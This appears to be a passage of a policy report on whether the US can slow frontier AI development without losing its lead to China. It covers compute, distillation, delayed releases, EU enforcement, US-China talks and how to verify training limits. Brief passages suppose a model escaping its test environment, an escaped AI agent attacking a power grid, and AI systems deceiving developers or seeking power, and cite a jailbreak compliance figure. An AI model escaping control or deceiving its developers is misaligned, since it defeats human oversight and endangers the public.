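The Chinese government has shown no wish to slow down. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September proposal "fearmongering". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie had told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year.

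Singer thinks the official position reflects geopolitics and could change if Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Beijing would then have to decide whether to license such a model, lock it down or allow its release. A lockdown might only keep the model from the public while its developer continued to improve it.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies may slow down too, because they would have less to copy. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares them to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The article cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap between American and Chinese companies could almost double without distillation.

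Some Chinese executives see the same limit. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, he reasoned that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly allow ByteDance to surpass it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites this account and also mentions a report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said China would remain a follower forever unless it moved from imitation to originality.

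Epoch AI describes three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods faster than its richer rivals, reproducing their innovations, and using the outputs of those rivals' models. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. The other two still help, because a company that has caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to move ahead.

A slowdown could also lead Chinese companies to put more effort into inventing their own methods, because they would have fewer new American models to copy. This is a reasonable concern over several years, but experiments need compute, and a lack of it would still be their main obstacle.

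Chinese progress would therefore probably slow too, but by less than American progress. In the earlier example, American companies halved their rate of progress. If Chinese companies slowed by a quarter, the seven-month lead would last 28 months instead of 14.

### What a limit on compute would cost

In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined how a slowdown would affect the American lead. It considered limits on AI development, such as caps on compute or on automated research, separately from longer delays before companies release finished models. It concluded that limits on development would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

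By the conversion from IFP's estimates, explained earlier, each halving of American compute costs about 3.25 months of lead. The table applies it to the leading companies, starting from a ratio of 16 to 1:

| American compute kept | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation always saves 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
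| All | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

Nobody knows how the gains from distillation would change as the gap narrowed. If they stayed at 6.5 months, American companies would lose their whole lead by giving up three-quarters of their compute. But a company learns less from a model that is only slightly better than its own, so the last column is probably more realistic when the gap is small. On either assumption, American companies could give up half their compute and stay ahead.

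These are one-off losses. If American companies had half the compute they would otherwise have had, and both sides' compute kept growing at the same rate, the lead would shrink once and then stay about the same. A freeze would reduce the lead much more, because American companies would lose up to another 3.25 months every time Chinese compute doubled.

The conversion is based on past progress, so it is a rough guide to the effect of a deliberate cut. The LessWrong estimate that algorithms improve 60-fold a year implies that halving compute would set a company back only about two months. But a sudden cut could also disrupt the company's plans, which a smooth trend doesn't capture.

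Parrack reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He proposes limiting research and development while companies continue to deploy AI. He estimates that the US has 9 times as much compute as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He thinks this lets the American lab do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't run every experiment in parallel. If the two labs were equally capable, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29% of its current compute (1 ÷ 3.5).

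He also argues that a country can use compute to run more AI workers. Suppose the United States had nine units of compute for every Chinese unit. If China put half its compute into research and an American project matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run workers and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. That advantage would be valuable even if both countries had equally good models. It would help less with a task that needs only one very capable model, such as finding a single unknown flaw in a power grid.

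### What a delayed release would cost

If American companies finish models as usual but wait longer before releasing them, Chinese companies have to wait longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month delay. If copying and other fast-following save Chinese companies about six months, a six-month delay in access to new models may hardly change the balance between the two countries' companies.

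Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The Chinese model is seven months behind by release date but nine months behind the finished American model. Now suppose the American company waits until September to release its model:

- If the Chinese company doesn't depend on American models at all, it still catches up in October. It seems to be only one month behind, but the real gap is still nine months.
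- If its progress depends entirely on access to the American model, it catches up the following April. It is again seven months behind by release date, and the real gap has grown to 15 months.

The truth probably lies between these cases, so delays should preserve or even widen the American lead, while making it look smaller to anyone who compares only the models on sale. Politicians who judge the lead by those models might then demand an end to the delays just when the real lead was growing.

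Delayed releases also do less for safety than slower development does. Companies would have more time to fix software flaws and strengthen their safeguards, but capabilities would grow as fast as before. A finished model can escape from its developer's test environment or help build its successor even before its release.

ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue during a delay, but doesn't think the money would necessarily go to their Chinese competitors. Customers might keep using older American models, for example.

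### What could close the gap faster

AI that speeds up AI research could make these estimates wrong, because they assume that compute affects progress in about the same way as before. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because it helps to build its successors. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier gives a rough idea of how much this could matter.

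Suppose AI assistance doubles the speed of research, and American companies give it up completely. If Chinese companies are seven months behind, their models become good enough to provide the same help after about seven months. From then on they gain a month on the Americans every month, so they draw level after about 14 months. This is an extreme case, since the doubling is uncertain and Chinese companies have less compute for AI researchers to use. But the United States could lose its lead if it had a lasting ban on AI-assisted research and China had no similar rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for such research would reduce the lead by far less.

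Limiting only automated research might help American companies stay ahead. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage becomes an algorithmic one, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers. But companies would lose that algorithmic advantage if they stopped using the chips for research.

Beijing could also pool the country's compute. Parrack considers the possibility that China does this and the United States can't. By the estimates given earlier, all Chinese companies together had less than twice as much compute in April 2026 as OpenAI alone had a few months before. A single Chinese project with most of the country's chips might therefore have rivalled any one American company. But it would have had to take those chips from paying customers, and more than a third of the chips were in data centres abroad. The November rule on rented chips makes such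 a project even harder.

Better Chinese chips are a slower threat. Huawei's output is tiny beside Nvidia's and, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic, will halve as a share of Nvidia's in 2027. Qian adds that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but can't make up for its shortage of chips and memory. The gap wouldn't change much during a slowdown of a few months, but a slowdown of several years would need regular review.

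The theft of model weights would have the most sudden effect. A Chinese company with a copy of the best American model could move ahead if it trained the model further while American companies held back. Frontier companies are not on track to protect themselves against state hackers, according to a 2024 RAND study that Parrack cites. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because the companies could use the time to improve their security. But if security stays weak, a slowdown gives spies longer to steal a model before a better one replaces it.

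### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Anthropic gives several reasons to fear a Chinese lead. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish their opponents, and powerful AI could do much of that work. It could also strengthen China's army and hackers. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

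Weaker safeguards are another reason to worry about Chinese companies overtaking American ones. According to Anthropic, the US government's testing centre found that a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. If a company with such weak safeguards built the most advanced models, the risk of accidents and misuse might be greater, whatever its government intended.

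Critics doubt that a lead in AI models would matter as much as Anthropic suggests. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when a country also needs factories, energy, engineers and allies. It also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant.

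People who think advanced AI will be very hard to control go further and argue that companies are racing for the chance to cause a disaster themselves. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that this may be the central view on the forum. If every developer is likely to lose control of its AI, the developer's nationality matters much less.

The disagreement depends partly on how bad people think a rival's success would be compared with a disaster, which the race model calls enmity (*e*). Suppose a Chinese success is half as bad as an AI disaster, so that *e* is 0.5. If a slowdown cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of American success by the same amount, it is worthwhile as long as it shifts no more than 20 points from American success to Chinese success. If a Chinese success is as bad as a disaster, the limit is 10 points. The evidence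 on compute and delayed releases suggests that a slowdown of a few months would raise the chance of a Chinese lead only slightly. Someone who still opposes it must therefore expect the extra time to add very little safety, or fear a Chinese lead more than a disaster.

Others object to calling the competition a race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says the word oversimplifies, because the two countries have different goals. It describes the United States as leading in large agentic models and China as leading in physical AI, such as robots. A slowdown in frontier models would affect these two areas very differently.

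American companies also benefit from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have used it to argue for looser regulation and military contracts. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Companies can benefit from a warning that is true, but their interest in it is a reason to ask for evidence that a particular rule would make them lose the lead. Zuckerberg's warning was general and didn't include that evidence.

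Qian thinks the problem is largely psychological. Evaluations keep finding Chinese models months behind, but Americans worry that China has some other advantage, in talent, electricity, data or the adoption of AI. Many of these advantages matter little for frontier models. For example, Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese and American companies train on much the same web text. Even if the measured American lead grew, someone could point to another area where China seemed strong and say it was too early to slow down.

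This is a strong objection to Amodei's limit as a guide for governments. A government could answer it by setting a minimum lead in advance, such as six months on an agreed index, and slowing development whenever the actual lead was longer.

The state newspaper China Daily described the call for a slowdown as a coordinated response to Chinese competition, meant to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies in the United States and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese experts quoted by Qi said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China.

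State media have their own reasons to describe American policy this way, and the accusation leaves out the incidents that led Amodei to write his essay. But it has some basis because he openly wants to combine a slowdown with measures that keep China behind. China Daily also said the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, and welcomed a planned dialogue on AI safety.

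Anthropic expects China to cooperate more readily if the United States is far ahead. Chinese leaders could do so if they concluded that they couldn't win a race. But they could also conclude that a joint slowdown would keep them in second place, and refuse to take part until they had caught up.

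## Can safety practices spread from Western companies to the rest of the world?

A Western company's safety rules don't bind developers in Hangzhou or Moscow, but those developers may copy them, which is the strongest argument for company-level governance. So far, Chinese companies have mostly copied practices that required little sacrifice or suited their government, and no major one has copied the promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous. Governments could impose rules on companies that won't adopt them voluntarily, but the United States and China have agreed on little more than a channel for reporting incidents.

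### Example and reputation

When a company publishes a safety rule, its competitors get a text they can adapt, and employees, customers and politicians can ask those competitors why they have nothing similar. Safety frameworks spread quickly this way among Western companies. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In September 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 turned this voluntary practice into a legal duty for Anthropic's competitors.

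Loopholes seem to spread in the same way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all added their clauses about competitors between October 2024 and April 2025.

It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies followed Western examples. Their pledges of December 2024 came seven months after the Seoul commitments and cover many of the same subjects, so some borrowing is likely. But they leave out risk thresholds and the promise not to deploy models that exceed them. Companies that mainly wanted a good reputation abroad would have had more reason to include these parts, which would reassure foreigners most. Chinese officials and companies seem instead to have adopted a Western format and chosen the content that suited them.

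The cyber restrictions of late 2026 have a similar mix of possible causes. Tencent weakened its new model's attack skills after Beijing's draft export ban, and the draft is enough to explain that decision. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of copying. It came two months before the draft and four months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and it also gave security partners early access. Even so, a company could become worried without an American example if it found that its own model could break into computers.

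Western companies may have more influence when they publish their failures. The Chinese standards committee TC260 supports its warnings with reports of misbehaving models, and American companies and researchers had already published similar findings. Chinese officials can use such evidence without accepting an American company's rules.

The main weakness of this route is that copying is voluntary. A developer that is behind, short of money and keen to attract users gains the most from skipping an expensive precaution, and a competitor's good example does little to change that incentive.

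### Shared research

Published safety methods spread more easily than promises, because a developer can use them without admitting it is following a rival. The most successful example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Developers around the world now use it or a variant, largely because it also makes chatbots more useful.

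Methods that only make a model safer have less commercial appeal, but some suit Chinese companies well. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and its other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. That resistance is valuable for companies that publish their weights, since users can easily remove trained refusals. However, the experiment used models with 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many.

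Chinese developers already use some shared methods. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its tests with the British institute's software, and Z.ai monitors GLM-5.3's reasoning for signs of misuse, a technique similar to one OpenAI described in 2025. The most sensitive methods are harder to share, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain information that helps an attacker.

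Scientists also meet directly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers. In Venice that September, they called for research into how countries could verify each other's safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them.

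Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, published the same month, covers most of the dangers on the Beijing list. Yao is also a prominent figure in China's AI safety association, so these ideas can reach Chinese officials. But the participants don't decide when DeepSeek releases a model, and China has not turned their red lines into binding rules for developers.

### Access to the European market

The European Union can demand safety practices as a condition of doing business there. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), all providers must document certain information about their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address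 large-scale risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Under the EU's AI Act, most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced category, which has stricter rules, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The largest Chinese training runs have used about twice that, so at least some Chinese models should fall into this category if they are offered in Europe. Developers that publish a model's weights are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model is in the most advanced category. On paper, European law therefore requires Chinese companies to deal with dangers that binding Chinese rules barely cover.

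A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies adopt a safety framework much like the ones Western companies already have. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, and none appears to have joined since. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

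The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and the Commission has confirmed only that these went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data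 summaries nor taken part in informal talks. Chinese companies may be among them, but the Commission hasn't named the recipients of the safety requests. The requests come before any formal proceedings. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Earlier cases suggest that Chinese companies adapt to foreign rules when compliance is cheap. DeepSeek told Italy's data-protection authority in January 2025 that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. When South Korea suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app the next month, the company revised its privacy policy, and the app was available again by the end of April. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons costs far more than revising a privacy policy.

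Open weights are the main obstacle to European enforcement. The AI Office can block a chatbot, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It may also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. European businesses that build products on Chinese models are easier to reach, and they could press the developers for the documents they need. That pressure would work best on developers that want European customers, and hardly at all on one that publishes a model without seeking them.

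### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

An agreement between governments could reach every Chinese developer at once, because the Chinese government can impose rules on all of them. The US and China held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safety rules in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led another formal dialogue on AI, the first held as part of the two countries' trade talks.

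At their White House summit that month, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The American and Chinese texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the day he received Xi, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

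Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November (United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

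Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange is the most promising item for spreading safety practices, though it has received less attention than the hotline. Chinese regulators already run an approval process with numerical pass marks, and could add tests for dangerous capabilities if convinced they were needed.

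The incident channel has a more limited purpose. If an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, for example, the American government could use it to explain that it had not ordered the attack. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

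California's AI law and China's cybersecurity rules already require some incident reports, but California's law isn't national, and China didn't write its rules for AI agents. The US and Chinese governments also haven't published a definition of an incident, which could include a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or even a market crash, as one investor pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

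Specialists doubt that the talks will go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks a treaty like those on nuclear arms is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### The Shanghai organisation and the United Nations

China has also created its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Its members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but no major Western democracy.

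WAICO includes Russia, where no company signed the Seoul commitments, so it could reach developers that those commitments don't. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement promises to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. But WAICO's published aims are general and include no capability thresholds, inspections or duty to withhold a model. It could develop such rules later, but for now it is better placed to spread Chinese technology and expertise than to restrain developers.

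Many of its members also fear that rich countries will use safety rules to keep technology to themselves. Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg adds that a few rich companies can most easily afford the extensive testing American companies propose. Western companies could answer part of this objection by sharing their testing tools and helping others use them.

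The UN includes almost every country but has little power over AI developers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can make binding rules. The Security Council can impose duties on all countries, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

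Amodei proposed to the Council that countries start with something all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify each other's promises and set up a global alert system. China's foreign ministry says it wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

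### How could anyone verify a limit on training?

Suppose that the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at most, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run:

- At 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds (10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴).
- This is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days.
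- At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they need about 40 megawatts of power.

A single site of that size is hard to hide from satellites, but the images don't show which chips are inside or what they are computing. Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips are, visit data centres and check what the chips have computed.

A trusted server can help to verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away (300,000 kilometres a second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). Nvidia has developed software based on this idea, but customers choose whether to install it.

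Checking what the chips have computed is harder. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts to check whether the record was true and matched the fingerprints.

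Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a country had registered 2.8 million chips and secretly used 29,000 of them, about 1%, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But this requires chips with tamper-resistant logs, and sampling would miss unregistered chips. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of the number of smuggled chips in China differ by enough chips for about 40 forbidden training runs at once.

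| Task | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Sales and customs records, optional location software | A register that includes smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Inspect data centres | Satellite images, building permits, power records | A right to enter sites in the other country |
| Check what chips computed | Research proposals and prototypes | Secure logs that both countries trust |
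| Test models | Government-backed testers in the United States, Britain and China | Access to the other country's unreleased models |

Even with perfect chip counts, governments would have to lower the limit regularly and test the finished models. If the estimate that algorithms improve 60-fold a year is right, a developer could match this year's 10²⁶-calculation model next year with less than 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, far below the limit. Developers can also spread reinforcement learning over several smaller sites, because much of the work is generating practice answers.

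Companies would also have to give inspectors access to trade secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, even though it had invited METR in, and it would presumably show Chinese inspectors much less. A rough count of very large data centres therefore looks feasible much sooner than a reliable check on what each company trains.

### Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement?

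Supporters of export controls see them as leverage. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September, so the United States could offer to loosen them in return for inspections or safety tests. It could also limit chip sales to China to chips that report their location. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks, which fits Anthropic's view that a larger lead would encourage cooperation.

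The Chinese government argues that the controls are a way to hold China back. In July, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)). When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

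US export controls on chips make verification especially difficult. Inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres would also learn which ones had been smuggled in, and the United States could use that information to tighten enforcement. Beijing would have little reason to admit inspectors without a promise about future chip sales or protection from the consequences of what they found.

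The controls haven't stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the American rule on rented chips took effect, and China's account of the meeting still included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But the published results include no exchange of chips for safety measures. The controls are useful as leverage only if the United States is willing to loosen them in return for something, and Trump's cabinet is divided over selling chips to China. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell only older chips and would accept selling none.

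As Trump acknowledged, the leverage will also shrink if China replaces American chips with its own. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy because they were trying to build their own chips. About a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies already comes from Chinese-made chips. Nvidia's location software can't track those, so the United States would need Beijing's cooperation to count them.
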